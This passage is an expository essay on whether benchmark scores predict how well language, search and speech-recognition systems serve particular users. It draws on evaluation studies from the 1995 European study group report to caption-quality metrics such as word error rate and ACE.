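# Benchmark Scores and Fitness for Particular Users

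## What a benchmark measures and what a user needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Testers run it on a system without involving the people who will use that system. GSM8K, for instance, is a collection of grade-school math word problems. The tester gives each problem to a language model, extracts the number from its answer and counts how many numbers match the stored ones. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and different laboratories can compare their results on the same one. Developers use them to track progress, and buyers use them to choose between products, assuming that a higher-scoring system will serve their users better. That may be true for a particular group of users, but the score may also be unrelated to how well a system serves them, or the higher-scoring system may serve them worse.

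The European Commission was preparing to fund a round of speech and language projects, wanted users' needs to drive them, and asked an ad hoc study group how to assess the results. The group responded with *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation* (Crouch, Gaizauskas and Netter, 1995), an interim draft that does not state Commission policy. Its central claim is that there is little point in measuring a technology's performance if the measurement is unrelated, or inversely related, to how well the finished systems suit their users.

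The editors use cars as an example. Speed is a good measure of a Formula 1 car for a racing team, but a poor guide for someone who drives to work and to the supermarket. The example can be taken further than the editors took it. A single seat and very little ground clearance help a car on the track but make it unsuitable for the school run, so past some point, making a car faster also makes it worse for a family.

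### Two kinds of assessment

The study group divided assessment into two kinds. In technology assessment, such as running a benchmark, an evaluator measures how well a system or one of its components performs a task apart from any particular user. The evaluator wants to know how much progress the developers have made and from what starting point, why one technique is preferable to another, and whether the system meets its specification. In user-centred assessment, an evaluator measures how well a system serves its intended users at their own tasks in their own conditions. The evaluator finds out what the users require, how classes of user differ, what in their surroundings affects the system's usability, and whether they are satisfied with it.

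The editors used the term "user adequacy" for what user-centred assessment measures. Hirschman and Thompson, in a survey of the same field, spoke of a system's fitness for a purpose. "Fitness" is the handier word, and here it means how well a system serves a given group of users for a given purpose.

Language systems do much that users never see. A translation program turns one text into another, and the user cares about both. To do this, the program may parse each sentence into a tree showing its grammatical structure, which the user neither sees nor wants to see. Crouch and colleagues called translation a "user-visible" task and parsing a "user-transparent" one, meaning that the user doesn't see it. The same task can fall into either category depending on the user. Translation is user-transparent for someone who searches a multilingual archive and wants only the facts.

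Researchers in the 1990s scored parsers by comparing their trees with trees that experts had agreed on. This measure makes sense to people who build parsers, but it is several steps removed from anyone's success with a translation program, and hardly anyone had checked whether better scores led to that success. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, found the same gap in the American speech-recognition tests, where evaluators assumed that a better component makes a better whole, and advised, "Don't look at the system, look at its role".

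### The user and the right system

End-users work with a system from day to day, and procuring users pay for it. End-users probably want easier or more interesting work, while procurers want productivity and may not much care how they get it. A procurer can therefore be content with a system that its end-users detest, and a count of documents per hour would not reveal the problem. Crouch and colleagues recommended a separate questionnaire on whether people like the system, because staff who fear for their jobs may perform extremely well on one they hate. People who never use a system may also have a stake in it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who takes clinical notes with a language model, where the quality of the notes matters most to the patient.

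Before assessing fitness, an evaluator needs a user profile, a description of a group's abilities, knowledge, goals and working conditions. The study group wanted it to contain facts about the users (training, eyesight, how often they will use the system), their opinions about what they want, and recordings of them using the system. These sources can contradict each other, and comparing them helps the evaluator work out what the users really need. The evaluator can then use the profile to write a concrete test. The editors' hypothetical example was that after 75 minutes of training, 40 typical users should complete 80% of a set of tasks in 35 minutes, with fewer than 12 errors. Like a benchmark, this test has fixed tasks and a pass mark, but it also involves users.

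The study group also used a distinction from software engineering between verification and validation. Assessors verify a system by checking whether it does what its specification demands, and validate it by checking whether doing those things meets somebody's real need. A system can therefore meet its specification in full without meeting that need.

In *Accuracy and Suitability* (2005), Margaret King, an evaluation specialist at the University of Geneva, describes early programs for finding technical terms in a text. They were based on the idea that a term is a string of words that keeps recurring. The user set a minimum length and a minimum number of repetitions, and the program listed every string that met both. The programs did this correctly and would have scored full marks on a benchmark built from their specification, but very few terminologists or translators found the lists of any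 practical use. With the minimum length at one word, the list included ordinary vocabulary along with the terms. At two words, it left out every single-word term and still included strings such as "on the" and "given that".

King thought that correctness and usefulness coincide when the task is well defined. A program that sorts a list alphabetically is useful to anyone who needs an alphabetical list, so testing it for correctness is nearly all the assessment it needs. The two coincide less as tasks become more complex and people stop agreeing on the right answer.

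### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory has three systems that score 70, 80 and 90 on a benchmark. It recruits three groups of users and records how often each group succeeds at its own tasks with each system. All the numbers here are invented.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Correlation with score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark score | 70 | 80 | 90 | |
| Group A, success rate | 40% | 50% | 60% | 1 |
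| Group B, success rate | 60% | 50% | 40% | −1 |
| Group C, success rate | 50% | 55% | 50% | 0 |
| Average of the three groups | 50% | 51.7% | 50% | 0 |

The correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two measures move together. To calculate it, take each system's distance from the mean on both measures, multiply the two distances, add up the products, and divide by the largest total that distances of that overall size could give. The scores lie −10, 0 and +10 from their mean. Group A's success rates also lie −10, 0 and +10 from theirs, so the products are 100, 0 and 100. They add up to 200, the largest possible total is also 200, and r is 1. Group B's distances have the opposite signs, so r is −1: each better-scoring system serves these users worse, which is an inverse relation. For group C the distances are about −1.7, +3.3 and −1.7, the products cancel, and r is 0.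 (Group C's results do depend on the system, since success rises and then falls. The correlation picks up only the straight-line part of a relation.)

An evaluator who pooled the groups would see success rates of 50%, 51.7% and 50%, and might discard the benchmark although it predicts group A's results perfectly. A different mix of users could lead to the opposite mistake. If group A made up 80% of the users and the other two groups 10% each, the pooled success rates would be 43%, 50.5% and 57%, with r above 0.99. The benchmark would look well validated, even though group B's success rate falls ten points with each step up the ranking.

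A row like group B's might come about when developers direct their work at the wrong skill. The study group offered an example that it admitted was fanciful. Suppose developers of spell-checkers compete on a test of co-reference, which means working out that "she" and "the minister" are the same person. Doing well on this test requires hardly any skill at spelling, so the winners will be the teams that took the most effort away from spelling. The racing car is a different case, because the features that raise its score also make it worse for the family.

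Crouch and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that a technical metric would have no correlation at all with users' results. They thought it rather more likely that the correlation would be inverse for some tasks. They had no data for either opinion, and they complained that little was known beyond intuition, though they granted that intuition might well prove reliable.

### From a league table to a grid

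The proposed remedy, user validation, was to test the metrics as well as the systems. Evaluators would apply several candidate metrics to a variety of systems and, over the same period, test those systems directly with their users. They would then correlate the two sets of results to find the metrics that tracked users' success, and repeat the process if necessary. The editors expected this to take a long time and warned that some of the initial metrics might prove to be of "limited or zero validity".

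A designer with a new group of users could later look up which measurable properties had been associated with success under similar conditions, and choose components without first paying for an expensive user study. The finished system would still need testing with its own users.

The study group expected this to yield a grid, not a league table. The grid would have a row for each group of users or set of conditions and a column for each system or setting. On the invented numbers, a league table would simply put system 3 first, but a reader from group B could use the grid to pick system 1, and a reader from group C could pick system 2. The editors also wanted the grid to show which properties make a system suit its task. This is harder to do but more useful, because buyers can look for those properties in products the grid doesn't cover.

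Systems built for different jobs have no common score to correlate, so the study group proposed comparing them part by part. A program for writing documents and a program for retrieving them may both have to split text into words and analyse the word forms. Evaluators can test that step in both, even where the finished products can't be compared. The group called this arrangement "braided" because the chains of sub-tasks join at some points and separate at others. In *ELSE Presentation*, Paroubek traces the architecture of ELSE, a later European evaluation project, to this braided arrangement.

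Validating a metric takes a lot of data. With only three systems, a benchmark unrelated to a group's results would still rank them correctly one time in six, and in exactly the reverse order just as often. Crouch and colleagues suggested treating snapshots of one system at different stages of its development as separate systems, which adds data points and keeps the users and the task constant. In *A Blueprint for a General Infrastructure for Natural Language Processing Systems Evaluation*, which described ELSE's plans and had two of the 1995 editors among its contributors, Blasband and Paroubek (1999) agreed that technology assessment should ideally predict results with users. They thought it would take many user studies to learn when the predictions are correct.

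In their account, users notice an improvement only when a technology crosses a threshold, and gains between thresholds are imperceptible in use. If that is right, an evaluator who samples systems from between two thresholds will find a correlation near zero, while one who samples across a threshold will find a strong one, even with the same benchmark and users. A flat result over a narrow range of scores is therefore weak evidence against a metric.

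Another difficulty is that a user study measures the person together with the system. In *Evaluating Symbiotic Systems*, King and Underwood (2006) concluded that programs that work only in close interaction with an expert over vast amounts of data are hard to evaluate through either technology assessment or user-centred assessment. They had no proven solution.

### The case for shared tests

The study group doubted that systems could be compared by dropping benchmarks and testing only with users. Its members considered lending one project's users to another project's system, or exchanging subject matter between projects, but conceded that every such scheme sounded over-optimistic because user groups differ too much. Technology assessment lets evaluators abstract from particular users, but the editors insisted that this does not mean ignoring them.

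Shared tests also spread good methods. The American defence research agency DARPA (at times called ARPA) had for some years run evaluations in which many teams tackled the same task on the same data. Crouch and colleagues observed that when one team's technique did well on a sub-task, the others tended to adopt it. They added that competition stops developers from becoming complacent, which helps users who lack the expertise to detect complacency themselves.

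The history of speech recognition is probably the best evidence that a benchmark can help users without involving them. As Blasband and Paroubek tell it, the field had no standard measure in the 1970s and early 1980s. Most developers claimed recognition rates above 99%, and none of several very different approaches was clearly ahead. DARPA's first common tests, in 1987, involved no users. They showed that real performance was well below the claims and that statistical methods beat those based on hand-coded knowledge. Investment moved to the statistical methods, and by the mid-1990s dictation products were selling well. Blasband and Paroubek found one advertised in 1998 for 39 dollars.

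One respondent to the study group's questionnaire, which drew only about ten replies, also argued that relying on what existing users already think they want brings "a huge inertia" into technological development, because people are poor judges of whether they need something they have never had.

King objected to the plan while the 1995 report was being prepared, and the editors printed her objection in a footnote. She saw a tension between involving a specific community of users throughout a project and asking the same project to join a comparative test. User communities have specific interests, she argued, and it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to get them to collaborate on anything else. She suspected that they would have no use for common test data unless it matched their own concerns.

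The editors replied that comparison spreads techniques between projects and identifies promising technologies for later systems, even if the present one is committed to something inferior. They also argued that testing a system on material outside its intended use shows whether it can adapt when the job changes, as jobs usually do. These points are reasonable, but most of the benefits come later and go to users in general, while King's point was about whether a particular community would give up its time now.

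The practical recommendations go further towards meeting her. They are to start with a few willing projects whose tasks overlap, build the common data from material each project had already collected for its own purposes, keep costs low and pay for the additional work. The questionnaire respondents disagreed about this too. One called building up from existing projects "just hopeless", and another thought that imposing a common test from above "looks disastrous".

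King's doubt seems to have been sound, at least in the short run. Four years later, Blasband and Paroubek reported that nobody had yet done comparative user-centred assessment, except in one part of TREC, the American programme of document-retrieval tests. Sparck Jones, who had contributed to the 1995 report, was still asking for something like the grid in 2006. In *What's the value of TREC*, she wrote that the programme had shown which simple methods work decently almost everywhere, and should turn to advising people which method to use in their particular circumstances.

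King took part in a different effort, the European standards group EAGLES, which developed a procedure for deriving tests from users' needs. King (1997) describes a small exercise in matching systems to users. Evaluators drew a profile chart for each type of system and each type of user, then paired the most similar charts. To check the method, they filled out questionnaires on behalf of further, hypothetical users and saw whether it produced the matches they expected. The check therefore compared the method with the evaluators' own expectations, not with results from actual users.

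### The user inside the benchmark

King later made another argument about benchmarks that leave users out. Everyone who builds software believes that someone will find it useful, so anyone who chooses which functions to test has already guessed what some unnamed community of users needs. On this view, every benchmark is implicitly designed for some group of users, and the problem is that nobody has described that group.

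Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, looked for signs of that user in 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. They searched the text benchmarks for conventions that differ between countries in spelling ("color" or "colour"), the order of day and month, 12-hour or 24-hour time, and miles or kilometres. Most of the matches in each text benchmark were American, from 62.4% in MedQA, which contains medical examination questions, to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. These are shares of the matches, not of the items. Only about 6% of the items in one benchmark contained any such convention, against 78% in DROP, a reading comprehension test. With spelling excluded, American conventions were still the majority in eight of the 11.

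The captions in four of the five image collections mention the United States more than any other country, and those in the fifth mention Iceland most. A country's share of mentions correlates with its share of world economic output, with an average r of 0.78.

Spelling and date conventions can affect a score directly. Nayeem and Rafiei took answers that DROP's official scorer accepts in full and changed only the spelling or the order of the date. The proportion that counted as an exact match fell from 100% to 33.3%. The sample was tiny, with 12 pairs of answers to 11 questions, and the starting figure was 100% because they kept only answers that had full marks. DROP's second measure, which gives partial credit for shared words, fell only to 77.2%. With TruthfulQA, most of the scoring rules they tried left the verdict on correctness unchanged. Spelling should make no difference in a multiple-choice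 benchmark, where the scorer compares option labels. The experiment shows that a scorer can mark a right answer wrong because it follows British conventions. It doesn't show how often that happens to the output of real systems or whether it matters to British users, since the audit involved no users.

Nayeem and Rafiei's finding about documentation comes closest to the 1995 argument. They distinguish source users, whose writing and judgments went into a benchmark, from target users, whose needs its scores are supposed to reflect. Two annotators graded how well the public documentation of all 16 resources covered each group, giving 0 if the information was absent, 1 if it was mentioned, and 2 if a reader could inspect it through data, metadata or rules. All 16 got a 2 for their sources and a 1 for their intended users and settings. A hospital that chooses a system by its MedQA score can look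 up where the questions came from, but it can't check from the documentation whether the score holds for its own clinicians.

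## Search engines: higher relevance scores and the people searching

Document retrieval researchers have run something close to the check that the 1995 study group asked for. Most of the field relied on the same kind of laboratory score, but around 2000 a few began giving high-scoring and low-scoring systems to people who had something to look up, to see whether the score made any difference to them.

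The laboratory method dates from experiments at Cranfield, England, in the 1960s, and TREC built its programme on it. It requires a test collection, which consists of documents, written search requests (TREC calls them "topics") and a list of the documents that human judges consider relevant to each topic. The judges read the combined output of the competing systems and mark each document, without doing any searching themselves. The evaluator then gives each topic to a system as a fixed query, and a program scores the system's ranking against the judges' list. Retrieval researchers call this batch evaluation.

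### Average precision

The best-known score is average precision. For each relevant document in the ranking, precision is the share of documents down to that point that are relevant. Average precision is the sum of these values divided by the number of relevant documents in the whole collection, so a relevant document the system failed to return counts as zero. The mean over all topics is the system's mean average precision.

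Suppose a collection holds two relevant documents and a system ranks them 1st and 3rd. Precision is 1/1 at the first document and 2/3 at the second, which average 0.83. Another system ranks them 1st and 10th, so precision is 1/1 and 2/10, which average 0.60. The first system is much better for a lawyer who must read both documents, but a searcher who needs only one finds it at the top of either list.

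| Ranks of the two relevant documents | Average precision | Results to read to find one | Results to read to find both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 3 | 0.83 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.60 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.58 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 20 | 0.55 | 1 | 20 |

In the last two rows, the ranking with relevant documents at positions 2 and 3 scores higher than the one with them at positions 1 and 20, but a searcher who needs one relevant document is better off with the second.

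The score also depends on documents that the searcher never sees. If the collection held a third relevant document and the system in the first row missed it, its score would fall from 0.83 to 0.56, even though the list on the screen would be the same.

### What the laboratory assumes

*Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) lists assumptions behind test collections, most of them taken from Ellen Voorhees, a long-time organiser of TREC. Hers are that the searcher's need stays the same throughout the search, that one set of relevance judgments represents the whole user population, and that the judges have found essentially all the relevant documents. The paper adds the assumption that there is only one way to express the need. These assumptions keep the cost of a test collection manageable, though most research groups still can't afford to build a large one alone.

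In 2001, Sparck Jones used an invented example to criticize scoring each document's relevance separately. A user wants documents on modern laser printing. One system returns a document on laser technology at rank 5 and a document on printing technology at rank 10. The first has a paragraph on printing, and the second has a very similar paragraph on lasers. Another system returns the same documents in the opposite order. Both rankings get the same score, and both documents count as successes. But after reading the document at rank 5, the user no longer has the same need, and the one at rank 10 may tell them hardly anything new.

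She accepted that controlled experiments have value, and she fairly presented the argument that evaluators should test how well systems find documents that match a request, because that is their core job. She replied that systems already did this respectably. Precision in ordinary conditions had levelled off at 30–40%, and even laborious manual work on the queries raised it only to about 50%. She thought researchers would learn more by finding out why people were searching and what they did with the results. She pointed out that web users may leave the results page quickly and follow links from site to site, and then the quality of the original ranking hardly matters.

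### Better rankings, similar results

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, compared two ways of ranking documents. The baseline, TF*IDF, favours documents that use the query's words often, and gives more weight to words that are rare in other documents. The other was a formula from the newer Okapi family. On 14 topics from earlier years of TREC, it raised average precision from 0.21 to 0.39, a gain of 81%, the largest among the five alternatives they tried.

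They then recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students and gave them six new topics, such as which countries import Cuban sugar. Each person searched three topics with one ranking method and three with the other, on identical screens, with 20 minutes per topic. The measure was instance recall, the share of the correct answers (countries, in the sugar example) that the person's saved documents covered.

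Searchers covered 33% of the answers with the baseline and 39% with Okapi. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that wide would turn up by chance about 23% of the time (p = 0.226), so the team could not conclude that Okapi was better. The whole gap came from the Cuban sugar topic.

The team also reran the batch evaluation on the six new topics, and the 81% gain shrank to 17.6%. They suggested that the baseline scored higher on the new topics because these had about three times as many relevant documents. Picking the best of several formulas on only 14 topics would also tend to exaggerate its lead.

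The smaller figure weakens the conclusion that batch and user experiments disagree. A 17.6% gain in the laboratory and an 18.2% gain with users are practically the same, and an experiment with 24 people and six topics is too small to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain. The results for single topics are better evidence of a disagreement. Searchers did no better on a topic about declining birth rates, where average precision more than quadrupled, from 0.05 to 0.23, and no worse on two other topics, where it fell by 26% and 57%.

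Turpin and Hersh followed this up in 2001 and added a question-answering task. According to Smith and Kantor's *User Adaptation* (2008), people answered the same proportion of questions correctly with both systems, but they entered three times as many queries with the baseline as with the improved system. When the task was to list instances, the difference in the number of queries was not significant.

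Both tasks are fairly demanding, and Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, thought it perhaps unsurprising that precision scores had failed to predict success at them. They turned to ordinary web searching and gave people result lists built to reach chosen levels of mean average precision. According to Scholer (2012), in *The Psychophysics of Search*, the level did not correlate with how quickly people found their first relevant document or how many they found in a set time.

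### How searchers compensate

Smith and Kantor tested the idea that people do well with poor systems because they change how they search. They asked 36 people to do 12 searches each to find good information sources for an imaginary boss, and offered 40 dollars to whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. The participants believed they were using Google, which did supply the results. For the middle four searches, a third of them got lists that began at Google's 300th result. Another third got lists that usually began there but occasionally began at the 120th result or the first. The rest kept the normal results.

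The experimenters detected no difference between the groups in how many good sources people found or how long they took. They concluded that people with the degraded systems were as successful as the others, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. People found an average of 1.7 good sources per search. Those whose lists always began at the 300th result found 0.6 fewer per search than the control group, with a standard error of 0.4. That is compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of more than half of the good sources.

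The changes in behaviour are clearer. People whose lists always began at the 300th result entered about one extra query every four minutes compared with the control group. In both degraded conditions, people marked a larger share of the good sources that appeared on the screen, so they seem to have scanned more carefully. They also saw fewer repeated results, and Smith and Kantor took this as a sign that they were less inclined to retry old queries. Among people given the consistently poor lists, the share of marked sources that were bad rose by 22 percentage points relative to the control group.

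Smith and Kantor also considered whether the control group made less effort because people who see plenty of good sources may pick a few and stop. The share of good sources that this group marked did fall by 24 points between the first four searches and the middle four. Hersh and colleagues had similarly found that the more familiar searchers said they were with a topic, the fewer answers they found, perhaps because they felt they already knew enough and didn't search thoroughly.

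If people search until they have enough, a better ranking saves them work but barely changes how much they find. An evaluator who records only how much they find will conclude that the better ranking didn't help, although the searchers in the 2001 question-answering experiment would presumably have preferred to type a third as many queries. The saving matters most to people who find it hard to type or to rephrase a question, and an experiment with librarians and university students is unlikely to include many of them.

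### Where people's results do follow the score

Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005), in *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?*, tested a much wider range of quality. They took the output of a strong retrieval system and corrected randomly chosen mistakes one at a time until the list reached a chosen level of accuracy. They measured accuracy as the average share of irrelevant text that a relevant piece of text outranks, so 100% means that everything relevant comes first. They hired 33 people but excluded six from the analysis who had not fully understood the task. For each topic, participants had to find every part of a many-part answer, with no time limit. One topic asked which US states and territories hold caucuses instead of primaries, and there were 19.

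As the accuracy of the lists rose from 50% to 98%, the average time per topic fell from 58 minutes to 40, and the share of the answer that people found rose from 38% to 56%. But the share found per minute rose only between 50% and 60% accuracy and again, steeply, between 90% and 98%, staying roughly flat in between. Blasband and Paroubek had described this pattern of thresholds.

Where a real system falls on this curve depends on the topic. Allan and colleagues' starting system averaged 47% accuracy on hard topics and 72% on easy ones. Even a modest improvement on the hard topics would therefore help users, while on the easy topics they estimated that accuracy would have to rise by a quarter or more to help anyone. However, the low end of the curve (50% and 60%) comes only from hard topics, and the high end (93% and 98%) only from easy ones. The team saw the same trends when they analysed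 the two groups separately, but neither group covers the whole range.

Even with nearly perfect lists, people had found little more than half of the answer when they decided they were finished. A better ranking can't do much about this. Some sign of how much remains to be found might help a patient researching a treatment or an intelligence analyst more than another few points of accuracy.

*Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (2010) reports a strong relation between precision and people's performance. The experiment used tightly controlled search tasks and interfaces that allowed only limited interaction. The finding is consistent with Smith and Kantor's account. People who can't rephrase the query or visit other pages have fewer ways to make up for a poor list, so its quality affects their performance more. Participants also judged relevance differently depending on how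 precise the results were. Together with the usual disagreement between judges, this can shrink the measured gain.

Scholer found a clear relation between relevance scores and search time in a more natural task by choosing a score that suited the task. Computer science students at RMIT University in Melbourne had to imagine that their boss urgently needed information, and to save one useful document. They typed their own queries, but the ten results came from lists the experimenters had arranged in advance. The TREC judges' rating of the top result varied between not relevant, relevant and highly relevant, while the other nine positions kept the same pattern of ratings. Median search times were 89.6 seconds with an irrelevant document on top, 80.9 with a relevant one and 70.5 with a highly relevant one.

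A score based only on the first result predicts success here because the task ends once the searcher finds one document. Average precision, which also rewards a system for finding the other relevant documents, failed to predict success on much the same task in 2006. It should do better for people who need every relevant document, such as the lawyer with two documents to read. Scholer concluded that evaluators must match the score to the task, and added that they still knew little about which scores suit which tasks.

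Scholer's timings also cast doubt on the common practice of treating judges' "relevant" and "highly relevant" ratings alike. In this experiment, merely relevant documents saved little time over irrelevant ones, and the difference could have been chance (p = 0.099). Highly relevant documents clearly saved time over both. Scholer recommended grouping merely relevant documents with irrelevant ones when a score allows only two grades.

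### Relevant to whom

Scholer then tested the assumption that one set of judgments can represent everyone. Each of 40 people judged 60 documents that TREC's judges had already rated, and on average they agreed with the judges on 62% of them. Some were generous and accepted most of the documents the judges had rejected. Others were strict and rejected most of those the judges had rated relevant but not highly relevant. He compared how much time searchers of each type saved when the list of results began with a relevant document.

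| Type of searcher | Number of people | Seconds saved by a relevant top result | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the TREC judges | 8 | 15.2 | 0.077 |
| Strict | 11 | 16.2 | 0.003 |
| Generous | 19 | 3.4 | 0.22 |

Half of these people gained almost nothing from an improvement that counts fully toward the score, probably because they were content with documents that the judges had rejected. The groups are small, and the figure for the eight who agreed with the judges could be due to chance. Still, a user profile for a search engine should record how choosy its users are as well as what they are looking for.

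The strict searchers may sometimes have been right. On one topic, nearly all the participants rejected six of the ten documents that the judges had rated relevant. The researchers read the documents and found that at least five didn't meet the conditions in the topic's description. Some contained only links to information, for example.

Search engines that answer with written text raise the problem again, because average precision needs a ranked list. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) argues that replacing the list with generated text undermines the foundation of established scoring methods. It proposes basing new measures on a model of how people use such answers, which draws on earlier studies of search behaviour. The model is a reasoned starting point but still theoretical, and a measure built on it would need the same validation with users that average precision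 received only decades after Cranfield.

Written answers also take away some of the ways people coped with poor rankings. People can skip a useless result in a list and try the next one, but with a single answer they have to notice that something is wrong before they know to rephrase the question. The quality of a generated answer may therefore affect people's results more directly than the quality of a ranking did. If so, a good measure of answer quality would be more useful to users than average precision has been.

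## Speech transcripts: word error rate for deaf viewers and for clinicians

A deaf person reading captions is less able to recover from errors than someone using a search engine, because they usually can't check the captions against the speech. Researchers nearly always measure transcript quality with the word error rate.

To calculate the word error rate, a tester compares the output of a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, with a reference transcript that people have accepted as correct. The tester finds the smallest set of edits that turns one into the other and counts the substitutions (S), where a wrong word replaces the right one, deletions (D), where a spoken word is missing, and insertions (I), where the recogniser added a word. If the reference has N words, the rate is (S + D + I) / N. A perfect transcript scores 0%, but the rate has no upper limit because a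 recogniser can insert any number of words.

### Errors of unequal weight

Every error adds the same amount to the rate. Suppose a pharmacist says "please do not take this with alcohol", which is seven words.

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| please do take this with alcohol | 1 deletion | 14% |
| do not take these with alcohol | 1 deletion, 1 substitution | 29% |

The transcript with half the error rate gives the patient the dangerous instruction. *Conversational Agents* (2022) also uses a missing "not" to illustrate the problem, and *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "depart at fifteen" transcribed as "depart at fifty".

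A speech recogniser can make fewer errors on the words that matter while making more errors overall. Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003) showed this with spoken requests for flight information in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*. A recogniser relies partly on the sound and partly on a language model, which estimates how likely each sequence of words is. They compared a standard language model, which predicts each word from the two before it, with one built around the details a traveller has to specify, such as the departure city. They ran the transcripts from both through the same understanding program and checked its results against hand-labelled meanings for 469 sentences.

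| | Standard model | Model built around travel details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word error rate | 8.2% | 12.0% |
| Wrong type of request | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| Errors in the details | 11.6% | 9.8% |

The second model made more mistakes in filler. It turned "a flight that flies from Memphis" into "a flight the flights from Memphis", and the program still found the right city. The standard model turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", which lost the airline's name.

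When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a recogniser better matched to the recordings, the word error rates fell to 6.0% and 7.6%. The advantage on details almost disappeared (9.0% against 8.8%), though the second model still misjudged the type of request much less often (3.8% against 6.8%). They concluded that errors in the details follow the word error rate more closely when that rate is low. In the first test, the second model took 180 times as long as the speech itself, which was far too slow for a real service at the time. No travellers took part, so this was still technology assessment, but the score measured something closer to what a traveller wants.

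### Captions and their readers

A caption reader has to interpret the words, as the program did in the flight experiment, and different readers do this differently. Eye-movement studies have found that deaf readers fixate on about 30% of the words in a text and tend to skip the predictable ones. Some researchers think that many deaf adults work out a sentence from its most frequent content words. If so, an error on a word they would have skipped does little harm.

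Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, built a score called Automated-Caption Evaluation (ACE) on this idea. They based each error's impact on how hard the correct word is to guess from the words around it, which they estimated from large collections of text, and on how far the wrong word's meaning is from the correct word's. Replacing "requested" with "request" changes the meaning little, while replacing "college" with "launch" changes it a lot.

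To weight the parts, they used data from an earlier study in which 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people read passages containing recognition errors and answered questions about them. Each question depended on one sentence, so the researchers could tell how well readers had understood each sentence containing an error. The weights that best predicted these results were 0.65 for unpredictability and 0.35 for distance in meaning. A sentence's score is the largest impact of any single error, divided by log N − log n, where N is the number of words and n the number of errors. The same error therefore counts for less in a longer sentence, and additional errors make the score worse.

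They then tested ACE on 30 other deaf and hard-of-hearing people. They ran recordings of one side of a staged business meeting through a weak speech recogniser, which made many real mistakes. For each of 45 sentences, they selected mistakes to make two captions with the same word error rate but very different ACE scores. In one example, the correct text was about sending information to "the lead recruiter for each of those teams". Both captions had a word error rate of 25%. The one containing "relief worker" and "chains" had an ACE score of 0.65, where lower is better. The other had lost only small words such as "on" and "we", and its score was 0.28.

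Participants saw each pair side by side, with the correct text above, and rated each caption on a ten-step scale from useless to useful. The captions with the better ACE scores got ratings 2.5 steps higher at the median. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with ACE and 0.11 with the word error rate.

The design of the experiment almost guaranteed a low figure, so the 0.11 doesn't show that the word error rate is useless for captions, though it is often quoted as if it did. All the captions had rates between 25% and 30%, and the two in each pair had identical rates, which left hardly any variation to predict anything with. The experiment does show that ACE can separate good captions from bad ones where the word error rate can't, which is useful for someone choosing between recognisers that make about the same number of mistakes.

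*Predicting the Understandability of Imperfect English Captions* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2019) describes ACE2, which also accounts for how an error makes the words around it harder to read. If "kitchen" becomes "kitten", for example, the next word, "area", is harder to understand. ACE2's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the 2017 ratings. Kafle and Huenerfauth also asked 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to rate 60 new captions from three recognisers, and the correlation with those ratings was 0.55, against 0.39 for the original ACE. The 2017 captions were an easy test because the researchers had chosen them to have widely different ACE scores, so 0.55 is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

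ACE can misjudge errors like the one in the pharmacist's sentence. When the recogniser drops a word, there is no wrong word to compare with the right one, so the 2017 version estimates the distance in meaning by multiplying the dropped word's number of letters by 0.05. Dropping "not" then counts as 0.15 and dropping "please" as 0.30. "Not" is also fairly easy to guess between "do" and "take", which would lower the other part of its impact. ACE could therefore give the dangerous transcript the better score, as the word error rate does. ACE was designed for captions in business meetings and tuned on how readers understood errors in them, so a hospital would have to validate it again with patients.

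*How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues, 2024) reports that kind of user validation for television. The researchers took the broadcast captions for 36 short clips and removed the delay between speech and text. Fifty-four deaf and hard-of-hearing people and 17 hearing people watched clips and rated the caption quality from 1 to 7. The captions appeared either a few lines at a time ("pop-on") or scrolling upwards ("roll-up"). The team compared the ratings with four scores, including a weighted word error rate that counts some types of error more heavily, based on surveys of caption users.

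| Score | Correlation with ratings, pop-on | Correlation with ratings, roll-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word error rate | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Weighted word error rate | −0.41 | −0.52 |
| ACE | −0.41 | −0.44 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.53 |

The correlations are negative because a higher error score should go with a lower rating. ACE2 did best, but with only 36 clips, the differences between the scores could easily be due to chance. The word error rate did much better here than 0.11, presumably because live captions vary a lot in accuracy. In the team's smaller pilot study, the rates ranged from 12% to 43%. Even so, Arroyo Chavez and colleagues concluded that none of the four scores can determine which of two captioned videos viewers will prefer.

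Their interviews suggest why. Viewers complained that they couldn't tell who was speaking, and all four scores ignore speaker labels. They also disliked captions that went by too fast or covered the names and headlines on the screen. In the pilot, 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers rated professionally made captions, which were about 99% accurate, at an average of 5.3 out of 7. In two of the four clips, half of them thought they saw errors. An accuracy score can't measure most of these problems, however it weights the words.

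Canadian regulators ran into the same difficulty when they adopted word error rate as a standard for television captions. Caption providers resisted, and the regulators withdrew the rule in 2016 after finding that live broadcasts couldn't reach the target. Such a rule can also do harm, because the words captioners cut to make fast speech readable count as deletion errors.

### Verbatim and cleaned transcripts

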